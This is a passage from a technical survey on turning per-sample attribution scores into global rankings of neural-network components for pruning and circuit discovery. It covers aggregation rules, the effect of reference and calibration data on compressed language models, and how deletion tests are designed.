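- Hidden neurons do not all have a variance of 1. This may be harmless, since a large weight matters less if the neuron hardly varies.
- The formula assumes that the baseline equals the average of the reference samples. With a variance of 1 and a gap of 2 between them, the score is more than twice $|w_k|$. LRP usually measures relevance against something closer to zero activation, and ReLU neurons have positive averages, so a gap is normal.
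- If two inputs are copies of each other, many different pairs of weights give the same predictions, and $|w_k|$ is no longer a fixed target.
- A nonlinear network has no single weight per component for the score to recover.

Dibaeinia and Sinha apply the rule to nonlinear models "by extension from this specific case". Their benchmarks compare the whole tool with rival tools and do not test the squaring separately. The rule is sensible, but they give no strong reason to prefer it to the mean absolute value in a neural network.

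### Samples with large outputs count for more

Because the relevances for a sample add up to its output score, a plain mean gives more influence to samples with high scores, and this can change the order:

| | Output | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 2 | 0.4 (20%) | 1.6 (80%) |
| Sample 2 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) |
| Mean relevance | 6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Mean share | | 40% | 60% |

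Component 1 ranks first by mean relevance because the second sample has five times the weight of the first, but component 2 ranks first when the samples count equally.

Yeom and colleagues weight all reference samples equally. They start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 at the correct class, whatever score the network gave it. Under the LRP rules, every relevance scales in proportion to this starting value, so the effect is the same as starting from the output score and dividing every relevance by it. They say they do this to keep the network's confidence on unfamiliar reference samples from affecting the ranking.

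For pruning, equal weights seem the better default, because each test image also counts equally towards accuracy. The output score is also a poor measure of confidence. A score of 10 with another class at 9.9 is less decisive than a score of 2 with every other class below zero.

Starting from 1 gives the samples equal weight only if no relevance is negative. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sample would dominate the average. For example, dividing 5 and −4.9 by their sum of 0.1 gives 50 and −49. If the output is negative, the division also reverses every sign, so components that lowered the score appear to have raised it. Yeom and colleagues avoid the cancellation problem with the positive-only rule, which they note assumes a positive output. With other rules, a researcher could divide by the sum of the absolute relevances in the layer.

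Keeping only each component's rank on each sample also removes differences of scale. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) use rankings to merge the results of several attribution methods for one input, not to combine scores across samples.

### Combining scores within a sample

The local score of a component is often already a sum. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues add up a filter's relevance over image positions, a transformer neuron's relevance over tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), and an attention head's relevance over pairs of positions.

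Adding up a filter's scores across positions makes sense for pruning, because pruning removes the filter from the whole image. Positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel, but Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that this helps. The epsilon rule produces noisy pixel heatmaps but ranks filters very well, and they hypothesize that adding up the positions removes some of the noise.

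Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, treat the same cancellation as an error. They study edges, the connections between components in a language model, and illustrate the problem with an example like this:

| Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | −10 | 12 | 2 |

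The first edge has by far the largest effects and ranks last.

To find out how often this matters, they scored the edges of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. They ranked the edges once by summing absolute scores over all positions and examples, and once by summing signed scores within each example before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% in a control that applied the same rule to different subsets of the data. For the top 10%, the differences were 12.1% and 2.3%. In this experiment, the aggregation rule changed the ranking more than the choice of examples did.

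They also object that sums favour edges with small effects at many positions. For example, an edge with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 0. When they replaced the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position, the top 1% changed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

Summing an edge's effects across positions can be reasonable if the researcher can only cut the edge at every position at once. In that case, an edge with two effects of 1.5 may well matter more than an edge with a single effect of 2. But if the researcher can cut an edge at one position and keep it at another, they need the effect at each position to decide where to cut, and the sum doesn't preserve it.

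Haklay and colleagues therefore score each position separately. This is easy when all the prompts have the same length and structure. Otherwise, they divide each prompt into spans by role, so that "war" in one sentence lines up with "Black Plague" in another. They add up the scores within each span and average over the examples. On three tasks and two models, the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour with far fewer edges than circuits without positions. Part of that reduction is expected, since a circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every position. The method requires the spans to come in the same order in every example, and scores can still cancel within a span or between examples.

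### Ranking within a layer or across the network

The pruning order depends on the global scores and on which components are ranked together. Suppose an engineer wants to remove two of four weights. Two of the weights, with scores of 9 and 8, feed one neuron, and the other two, with scores of 2 and 1, feed another. Ranking all four together removes the weights with scores of 2 and 1, which leaves the second neuron with no input. Ranking each neuron's weights separately (one row of the weight matrix at a time) and removing one from each neuron removes the weights with scores of 8 and 1. An engineer can also rank within each layer.

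Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues rank all the components they prune in one list. Yeom and colleagues argue that conservation makes LRP suited to this, whereas the gradient and weight scores they compare it with must first be rescaled layer by layer. But conservation gives every layer the same total, which favours components in small layers. Each filter in a layer of 64 receives on average 1/64 of the output, while the average in a layer of 2,048 is 32 times smaller. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues give this as the reason ResNet-50's first layers have high relevance. A single list will therefore prune more from wide layers, which is reasonable if they contain more components the network can do without.

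Conservation helps less when neurons are ranked by absolute value. The neuron that passed down 100 and −98 under the basic rule conserved its relevance of 2, but the absolute values add up to 198. In ViT-B-16, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that magnitudes under the epsilon rule grow towards the input, so ranking by magnitude protects the early layers for a reason that may have little to do with their importance.

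Ranking across the whole network can also lead to pruning that disconnects it. In the experiments of Yeom and colleagues, some pruning runs on VGG-16 ended early because pruning by the chosen criterion had cut every path from input to output. Limiting how much is removed from each layer prevents that. Yeom and colleagues also recommend pruning mainly convolutional layers to save computation, and mainly fully connected layers to save memory.

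### Whether global and local scores can agree

In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) prove that two requirements for global scores conflict with another set of plausible requirements. They motivate the two requirements with the example of a lender's model, which would be confusing if it treated age as crucial overall but irrelevant for every applicant.

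They work with input features, and their framework has two steps. First, a value function $\nu(x, S)$ says how much a set of features $S$ is worth for the sample $x$, for instance how well those features alone predict the outcome. Then an importance function $\varphi$ turns the values of all the sets into one score per feature. Writing $X$ for the whole dataset, the premises are as follows:

- **Value consistency.** The value of a set of features for the dataset is the average of its values for the samples: $\nu(X, S) = \mathbb{E}[\nu(x, S)]$.
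- **Importance consistency.** The global importance of a feature is the average of its local importances: $\varphi(\nu(X), f) = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(\nu(x), f)]$.
- **Marginal contribution.** A feature is at least as important as the gain from adding it to all the others.
- **Elimination.** Leaving other features out of the analysis never makes a feature more important.
- **Minimalism.** The scores are the smallest that satisfy the previous two requirements.

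Earlier work had proved that only one formula satisfies the last three premises. It sets the importance of a feature to the largest gain it brings when added to any set of other features:

$$\mathrm{MCI}(\nu, f) = \max_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{f\}} \bigl[\nu(S\cup\{f\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features. The first two premises together require that scoring the averaged values gives the same result as averaging the samples' scores. A maximum does not have this property, so the five premises cannot all hold.

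Harel and colleagues give a counterexample with two samples and two features. With the arithmetic slips in the printed version corrected, it runs as follows:

| Features included | Value for sample 1 | Value for sample 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Scoring each sample and averaging gives the two features 1 and 1.5. Scoring the average values gives them 0.5 and 1.

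The ranking stays the same in this case, but it can change when there is a third feature. Suppose feature 2 always adds 1.5. In one sample, features 1 and 3 add 2 if either or both are present. In the other, they add 2 only if both are present. Feature 1's largest gain is 2 in each sample, so its average score is 2 and it ranks above feature 2. If the values are averaged first, its largest gain is only 1, so it ranks below feature 2.

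For someone scoring the components of a network, the last three premises are the easiest to drop. They suit a scientist studying data, who doesn't want to overlook a gene because another gene carries the same information. The Shapley value violates them but satisfies both consistency premises, because it is a weighted sum of gains, and the order of summing and averaging doesn't change the result. However, two neurons that do the same job share the credit, so both may fall below the pruning threshold even though the network needs one of them.

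Value consistency holds when the value is an average over samples, such as the mean output or the mean loss. It fails for measures defined on a whole dataset, such as the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so a user who cares about one of those measures has already given up this premise.

Taking absolute values brings the conflict back, even without the last three premises. For component A, the average relevance is 0, and so is its absolute value, but the average of the absolute relevances is 4. A global score that uses the mean absolute value or the root mean square therefore can't be read as the component's effect on the average output. This is acceptable for pruning, where the effect on individual outputs matters more. LRP does not assign values to sets of features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the order of averaging and taking absolute values causes the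 same problem.

### What an average hides

All five rules ignore which samples the scores came from, so a component with scores of (6, 0, 0, 0) gets the same global score as C, which has scores of (0, 0, 0, 6). But pruning both would damage two samples, while pruning C and another component with scores of (0, 0, 0, 6) would damage only one.

An alternative is to group the samples by their explanations and average within each group. In the example with A, B and C, samples 1 and 3 have identical explanations, and sample 2 is closer to sample 4 than to either of them:

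| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over samples 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean over samples 2 and 4 | −4 | 1 | 3 |

A has the largest effect in both groups, although its overall mean is zero. An engineer could then keep every component that has a large score in at least one group. Mor and colleagues cite some earlier studies of text classifiers that also cluster local attributions instead of merging them into one list.

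Grouping requires choosing the number of groups, and it needs more data. Splitting thirty reference samples into three equal groups leaves ten for each average, so each group's scores depend more heavily on which samples happened to be in it.

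## How the choice of reference samples changes which components look important

Whether a researcher averages over all the reference samples or within groups, the scores estimate a component's average relevance over a population of inputs, such as all ImageNet photographs or all sentences of one grammatical form. The choice of reference samples determines the population. Engineers who compress language models face the same choice, but they call the samples calibration data.

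### One network, several mixtures

Suppose component P has a relevance of 6 on every input of class 1 and 0 on all others, while component Q has a relevance of 2 on every input. If a fraction $p$ of the reference samples belongs to class 1, P's global score is $6p$ and Q's is 2. P therefore ranks above Q only when class 1 makes up more than a third of the reference samples.

| Reference samples | Score of P | Score of Q | Ranked first |
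|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 only | 6 | 2 | P |
| Two classes in equal numbers | 3 | 2 | P |
| Three classes in equal numbers | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Ten classes in equal numbers | 0.6 | 2 | Q |

More generally, if group $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the reference samples and component $k$ has a mean relevance of $\mu_{k,c}$ within that group, the global score is

$$\bar{R}_k = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mu_{k,c}$$

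The groups could be classes, topics, languages or types of prompt. The researcher chooses the shares $\pi_c$. These shares affect a component's score only if its relevance differs between groups, so Q scores 2 under any mixture.

Collecting more samples of the same kind doesn't help. A million photographs spread evenly over ten classes would give a very precise score of 0.6 for P, but that score would still be wrong for someone who needs only class 1.

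Changing the population often also changes the output being explained. Researchers usually explain the score of the correct class, so replacing photos of dogs with photos of fire engines also replaces the "dog" score with the "fire engine" score. In a language model, they usually explain the score of a particular next token, and that token differs from prompt to prompt.

### From a thousand classes to part of one photograph

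In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) tried both broad and narrow reference sets on the image classifier ResNet-152. They scored neurons by conductance, the extension of integrated gradients to hidden neurons, with a black image as the baseline. They then set neurons to zero in order of their scores and tracked accuracy on test images.

With the whole training set as the reference, the ranking of neurons worked well in an early convolutional layer. Removing the highest-scored neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, and removing the lowest-scored first preserved accuracy better than removing neurons in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order of removal made little difference.

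Next, they averaged over photographs of a single category, with lemons as the main example. Removing the highest-scored neurons quickly ruined accuracy on lemons. Removing the lowest-scored neurons from the convolutional layer soon made accuracy on lemons very high, while accuracy on the median category fell lower than it did with random removal. Many neurons that score low for lemons therefore matter for other categories. The high accuracy on lemons may be misleading, though, because a damaged network that labels almost everything a lemon would also get nearly every lemon right.

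The reference set can shrink to one photograph, and Lundstrom and colleagues also rank neurons for just part of it. If $S$ is the set of pixels in a region and $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, the neuron's score for that region is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{S,j} = \sum_{i\in S}(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with both derivatives taken along the straight line from baseline to image. Summing over all the pixels gives the ordinary conductance, so a neuron's score for the region and its score for the rest of the image add up to its score for the whole image.

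Their photograph shows two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer once for a box around the right-hand light and once for the whole image, which they call the global ranking. The network's initial confidence was 0.9809. Removing the top 1% of neurons in the global ranking lowered the confidence to 0.9391 and scattered the pixel attributions over a broad area. Removing the top 1% in the box ranking raised the confidence to 0.9958 and moved the attributions from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. The network stayed confident until they had removed about half the neurons in the order of the box ranking.

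The highest-ranked neurons for the box probably helped the network respond to the right-hand light, but the network could do without them because it could still use the other light. So a neuron can be important for one region without being important for the output, even within a single image. We can't tell from one photograph how often the rankings for a region and for the output differ.

### General text, one task or one unwanted behaviour

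In language models, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use the dependence on reference samples deliberately. Their 2025 experiments apply LRP to these sets:

| Purpose | Reference samples | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 128 passages from C4, a collection of general web text; three separate draws | TinyLlama, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Finding a circuit | 128 sentences that pose one grammatical task; six separate draws | OPT-125M |
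| Reducing toxicity | 93 prompts that draw toxic replies, contrasted with 128 from C4 | OPT-125M |
| Reducing repetition | 53 prompts that draw repetitive replies, contrasted with 128 from C4 | OPT-125M |

For compression, they removed half the weights in every row of the weight matrices. They measured accuracy on seven tasks and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Pruning Llama-2-7B with LRP raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.48 to 7.14 and lowered average accuracy from 59.7% to 54.7%. Removing the smallest weights, which requires no reference samples, did much worse, with a perplexity of 16.13 and an accuracy of 51.3%. Wanda, a popular pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations it receives, did slightly better than LRP, at 6.94 and 55.9%. The three draws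 from C4 gave nearly the same results, with a standard error for LRP of at most 0.05 in perplexity and 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

The grammatical task, indirect object identification, is again to complete a sentence with the recipient's name. When individual weights in the feed-forward layers were scored with LRP or Wanda, the model could still do the task with far fewer of them than when they were scored with plain gradients or activations. LRP needed the fewest. None of the methods worked well for attention heads.

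The 128 sentences determined which weights are in the circuit, and a different task would have given a different circuit. The finished circuit is "input-independent", as Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues call it, only in the sense that a removed weight is gone for every input.

To remove an unwanted behaviour, they subtract one global score from another:

$$\bar{R}_k^{\text{diff}} = \bar{R}_k^{\text{general}} - \bar{R}_k^{\text{undesired}}$$

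They then remove components, starting with those that have the lowest difference. The toxic set contains prompts whose replies scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. For the repetition set, they asked ChatGPT to write prompts and kept 53 for which at most half the tokens in the model's reply were distinct.

Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layer of the feed-forward blocks, substantially lowered the average toxicity of the replies, in the best case without affecting perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, made replies less repetitive with little loss in perplexity. LRP worked better than Wanda and plain gradients for both behaviours, although the effect varied from prompt to prompt.

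Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues measured the prompt-by-prompt changes on the same toxic and repetitive prompts that produced the scores, and they mention no held-out prompts. The results therefore show that the removed neurons mattered for those 93 prompts, which is weaker evidence than a drop in toxicity on new ones. The researchers also chose the prompts for their extremely toxic replies, so almost any disturbance to the model would tend to lower the average toxicity. Wanda and gradients gave weaker results on the same prompts, which suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain the drop.

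The difference score also has a weakness, which a small example brings out:

| Component | General text | Toxic prompts | Difference | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.1 | 2 | −1.9 | Third |
| F | 5 | 8 | −3 | Second |
| H | −4 | 0 | −4 | First |

The method is meant to find components like E, which contributes to toxic replies and hardly matters otherwise. But it removes F and H before E, even though F matters a great deal for general text and H is irrelevant to the toxic replies. The stable perplexity suggests that few of the 100 removed neurons were like F or H. Requiring a small absolute score on general text would exclude such components.

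Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reference samples that isolate the unwanted behaviour without overlapping with general abilities. Their repetition prompts show how hard this is. Some are ordinary openings such as "Once upon a time", but others are "Stop, stop, stop" or "Repeat this forever:", for which a repetitive reply is reasonable. Components that score highly on those prompts may be responsible for copying, which a model also needs to repeat a name or quotation correctly. The toxic prompts presumably also differ from general web text in subject and vocabulary, and these also affect the difference score. Prompts on the same subjects that draw harmless replies would make a better comparison.

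### What activation-based pruning has in common with attribution

The largest experiments on reference samples come from work on compression, and most of them score weights by activations, not by attribution. Wanda gives the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ the score

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\sqrt{\sum_t a_i(t)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over all the tokens in the reference set. Apart from a constant factor, this is the root mean square of $a_i w_{ij}$, the contribution from which LRP also starts. LRP then multiplies the contribution by $R_j/z_j$, the relevance of neuron $j$ per unit of its input. Wanda leaves this factor out, so it measures how much signal a weight carries but not whether the signal affects the output.

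Wanda and LRP both combine measurements over reference samples, so the argument about populations applies to both, though the size of the effect may differ. When Wanda ranks the weights that feed one neuron, the reference samples affect the ranking only through one number per input, the overall size of that input's activations. An LRP score also depends on how relevance flows through the later layers, which changes with the prompt and can change sign. Attribution scores are therefore likely to be at least as sensitive to the samples as Wanda's. In a comparison on TinyLlama, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that the distribution of Wanda's scores hardly changed between individual passages, while that of LRP's scores varied more.

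SparseGPT, the other common method, also uses activations to choose which weights to remove, but it then uses the same reference samples to adjust the remaining weights to compensate. If its results change with the corpus, the cause could be the selection, the adjustment or both. Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so when two corpora lead to different results, it must have removed different weights.

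### Draws from one source and draws from several

To measure these effects, Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, compressed nine language models with four methods. Two of them, SparseGPT and Wanda, removed two out of every four weights. The other two stored weights at lower precision and were less sensitive to the calibration data. They drew ten non-overlapping calibration sets from each of five sources, and each set contained 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. This gave 1,800 compressed models, which they tested on 11 tasks.

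Sets from the same source sometimes gave quite different results. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-7B with each of ten sets from C4, accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. Williams and Aletras caution that RTE has far fewer questions than the other tasks, which makes its range less reliable.

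Averaging over tasks removes much of this variation. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for two of the models:

| Calibration data | LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | LLaMA-7B, Wanda | OPT-6.7B, SparseGPT | OPT-6.7B, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 53.9 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 52.5 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| RedPajama (mostly web text) | 53.3 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 50.5 |
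| RefinedWeb (filtered web text) | 54.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| Wikipedia | 52.0 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| Standard deviation across ten sets from one source | 0.4–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.1–0.2 |

On LLaMA-7B, Wanda gave almost the same accuracy with every source. This is not a general property of Wanda, because on OPT-6.7B it was as sensitive as SparseGPT, with a difference of 2.4 percentage points between the best and worst of all 50 sets for both methods. In three of the four columns, the differences between sources are several times as large as the variation between draws from one source, so they aren't just sampling noise.

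The best source also depends on the measure. With SparseGPT, Wikipedia gave the lowest task accuracy on eight of the nine models. But on all six LLaMA and Vicuna models, it gave the lowest, and therefore best, perplexity on WikiText, a test set made from Wikipedia articles. On LLaMA-7B, the perplexity was 9.96 with Wikipedia and 11.06 with C4.

Calibration sets that produce similar perplexity can produce very different task accuracy. When SparseGPT pruned Vicuna-7B with ten sets of news articles, the perplexity of the ten resulting models was 12.72 with a standard deviation of only 0.18, but their accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

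### Changing only which parts are kept

In *GRASPrune*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of components from later adjustments. Their method attaches a gate to every feed-forward channel and group of attention heads, trains the gates on a reference corpus with the weights frozen, and removes the parts with the lowest gate values. Because a gate multiplies a channel's activation, the gate's gradient is the activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Training therefore updates each gate using something close to a gradient-based attribution, computed from the prediction error instead of the output score.

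They pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 80% of its parameters, changing only which of three corpora they trained the gates on. One was the Penn Treebank (PTB), a standard collection of mostly newspaper text.

| Corpus for choosing parts | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on PTB | Perplexity on C4 | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.49 | 27.03 | 7.27 | 0.690 |
| WikiText-2 | 6.94 | 63.83 | 11.58 | 0.621 |
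| PTB | 12.77 | 11.99 | 12.97 | 0.594 |
| C4 | 8.64 | 43.87 | 9.34 | 0.608 |

Each corpus gave the lowest perplexity on its own kind of text. With PTB as the reference, the pruned model predicted PTB text much better than the full model, so the choice of parts had specialised it for that text. Task accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is only "moderately sensitive" to the corpus. That conclusion is reasonable for accuracy, but not for perplexity on PTB, which varied by a factor of five.

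Wang and colleagues use a corpus to choose which parts to remove, and again to rescale the parts that remain. With the same parts removed each time, the perplexity on PTB was 14.93 when they rescaled on PTB and 48.18 when they rescaled on WikiText-2. Switching the corpus for the whole procedure would therefore combine the effect of rescaling with the effect of choosing different parts. Any comparison of corpora that uses SparseGPT has the same problem.

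### When a task's own data does not help most

If reference samples make a ranking specific to a task, samples from that task should best preserve the model's performance on it. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* on nine tasks, three each in arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B, calibrating on question-and-answer pairs from each task in turn or on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

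A task's own data was the best of the ten options for only one of the nine tasks, which is about what chance would produce if matching the task made no difference. On e-SNLI, an inference task, the pruned model scored 55.4% when calibrated on e-SNLI itself and 59.6% when calibrated on WinoGrande, a commonsense task. Calibrating on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, gave the highest average accuracy over the nine tasks, at 38.7%, compared with 38.2% for the Pile. The unpruned model averaged 45.4%.

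The type of task did matter for arithmetic. On two of the three arithmetic tasks, all three arithmetic datasets worked better as reference samples than all six datasets from the other categories. We can conclude little from the third task, GSM8K, because even the unpruned model solved only 5.8% of its problems. There was no such pattern for inference tasks.

Bandari and colleagues also calibrated on nonsense and on badly formatted questions:

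| Calibration data | Mean accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|
| The Pile | 38.2% |
| GSM8K questions with answers, filling the whole passage | 38.0% |
| Random letters and digits | 27.8% |
| Ellipses | 22.4% |
| One GSM8K question per passage, then padding | 20.5% |

Meaningful text helps, but real questions followed by padding did worse than random characters. The average runs over tokens, so a passage containing one short question and nearly 2,000 padding tokens contributes mostly padding. Calling this reference set "128 arithmetic problems" would therefore misdescribe what was averaged.

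A similar problem may explain some of the results in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers 24 tasks and nine calibration sets. One of these sets, SST2, consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. After pruning with Wanda, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 66.6% of easy science questions correctly when the calibration set was C4, and 35.7% when it was SST2.

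SST2 was also a poor calibration set for its own task. Averaged over models, three pruning methods and two pruning rates, calibrating on SST2 gave 64.5% accuracy on SST2, the lowest of the nine calibration sets, while the best set gave 68.8%. On Yelp, which also tests whether reviews are positive, a Llama-3-8B pruned with SST2 data scored exactly 50%, which is chance level, while one pruned with PTB data scored 96.9%. SST2 sentences are short and Yelp reviews are usually much longer, so length and format may have mattered more than subject.

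Ding and colleagues recommend tailoring calibration data to the task, but their SST2 results fit poorly with that advice. Some of their Yelp scores are also weak evidence about calibration, because LLaMA-7B stays near 50% even with only 10% of its weights removed and may be unable to do the task in the format they used. Other tasks hardly depended on the calibration data. Average accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, stayed between 89.8% and 91.3% across all nine calibration sets.

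### Whether the dependence is a defect

Global scores need some dependence on the reference samples, although a ranking that changes when the network doesn't could be a reason to distrust them. If a component scored the same on toxic prompts as on encyclopedia articles, its score could not help anyone find what produces toxic replies. In the example with P and Q, an engineer who needs only class 1 should keep P, and one who needs all ten classes equally should give priority to Q, so a method that returned the same ranking for both would be less useful.

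This defence works only for differences between populations that the researcher meant to distinguish. Ten random sets from C4 represent the same population, so a range of 6.6 percentage points on BoolQ is a defect of the procedure. Padding is a different defect, because it changes the population unintentionally. Drawing several sets from each of several sources, as Williams and Aletras did, helps separate noise from real differences between populations.

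The evidence that scores become specific to a task is strongest where the reference samples closely resemble the test. Wang and colleagues found a clear match between corpus and perplexity, and Lundstrom and colleagues found one for lemons. The evidence is much weaker for the question-answering and classification tasks that Bandari and colleagues and Ding and colleagues tested, where a task's own data often did worse than general text.

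This may be because those experiments used activation-based scores, which don't measure whether a neuron's activity affects the answer. LRP does, so it should be better at identifying the components used for a task. The results of Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues fit this explanation. Wanda was slightly better for general compression, while LRP was better for finding a circuit and for reducing toxicity and repetition. But the task-specific results all come from OPT-125M, a very small model. Running LRP with the same corpora and tasks that Bandari and colleagues used would be a more direct test.

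Williams and Aletras recommend publishing the calibration data, testing a method with several calibration sets, and reading through the samples to remove odd ones. Reading 128 passages is feasible and would probably reveal a set that consists mostly of padding.

*NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) automates the selection of calibration samples. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which is closer to attribution than Wanda's score is. It then searches for calibration samples that keep the pruned model's outputs close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This could reduce the effect of chance in sampling, but someone still has to choose the population of inputs on which to compare the two models.

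## What deletion tests measure and what they depend on

Most experiments on reference samples judge a ranking with a deletion test, so their results depend on the test's design as well as the samples. Researchers also use deletion tests to check explanations of single images, removing pixels instead of components, and much of what they know about the tests' weaknesses comes from that work.

### The test as an algorithm

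A deletion test has five steps:

1. Sort the features or components by their scores.
2. Remove the next few in that order, putting a replacement value such as zero in their place.
3. Run the damaged network, or run the intact network on the damaged input, and record the output or the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a chosen fraction is gone.
5. Average the recorded values.

The average approximates the area under a curve of performance against the fraction removed. In the pruning tests of Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, it is

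$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} C\bigl(f_{i/m}\bigr)$$

where $f_q$ is the network without the lowest-ranked fraction $q$ of its components, and $C$ is its accuracy. With $m = 20$, the fractions run from 0% to 95%.

Removing pixels tests the explanation of a single prediction. Each image has its own ranking and curve, and researchers can average the curves over a dataset, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes. Removing components changes the network for every input, so a single ranking has to work for the whole evaluation set.

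What counts as a good curve depends on the order of removal:

| | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Good curve | Falls steeply at the start | Stays high until little is left |
| Good area | Small | Large |
| Part of the ranking it mainly checks | The top | The bottom |
| Typical use | Checking heatmaps | Pruning |

A method can do well in one deletion order and badly in the other. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the two orders as separate measures.

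A related test, insertion, starts with every pixel set to the replacement value and restores the most important pixels first. Restoring the top 100 pixels gives the same image as deleting all the others, so insertion passes through the same images as least-important-first deletion, in reverse order.

The area under the curve also doesn't capture the curve's shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* found that deleting pixels in the order given by integrated gradients made the output fall fastest at first among the methods it compared, but the fall later stalled. The best-scoring method can therefore depend on when the test stops.

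### Three choices of data

A deletion test of global scores involves three choices that are easy to run together:

- the reference set behind the scores;
- the evaluation set, meaning the inputs on which the researcher measures the damaged network;
- the replacement value, which often comes from data too, such as the average colour of a dataset or a neuron's average activation.

Using the same samples for scoring and evaluation makes a ranking look better than it is. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, and removing any one would lower the output by 1 on average. In a small reference set, each component's average effect differs from 1 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 100 components with the lowest measured effects score lowest only by chance, and their effects on those samples average about 0.12. If effects are additive, removing all 100 lowers the output by about 12 on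 the reference samples, but by 100 on new ones.

The experiment that reduced toxicity in OPT-125M had this weakness. Choosing settings by their test results causes a similar bias. If a researcher tries fifty LRP settings and reports the best, part of that setting's lead will be due to luck.

A held-out design uses three separate sets of inputs: one to compute the scores, one to choose settings such as the propagation or aggregation rule, and one to measure the damage from deletion once everything else is fixed. Redrawing the first set several times while keeping the third constant shows how much the result depends on which inputs were used to compute the scores.

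A heatmap describes one prediction, so it should be tested on the image it came from. A fair test of a global score needs new samples from the population the score describes.

### Comparing attribution methods by pruning

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues drew their reference samples from the ImageNet training set and measured accuracy on the validation set. They restricted the main comparison to three classes because, when pruning for all 1,000, the convolutional networks could lose only a few per cent of their parameters before accuracy fell, which made the methods hard to tell apart.

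The table gives the area under the pruning curve for 20 random seeds with ten reference images per class. A higher area is better because pruning removes the least important components first.

| Network and components | Optimised LRP | "Faithful" LRP | Positive-only LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, filters | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
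| ResNet-18, filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B-16, linear-layer neurons | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The "faithful" settings are combinations of LRP rules that earlier researchers recommended because they give good heatmaps. The optimised settings came from a search for the largest area under this same curve.

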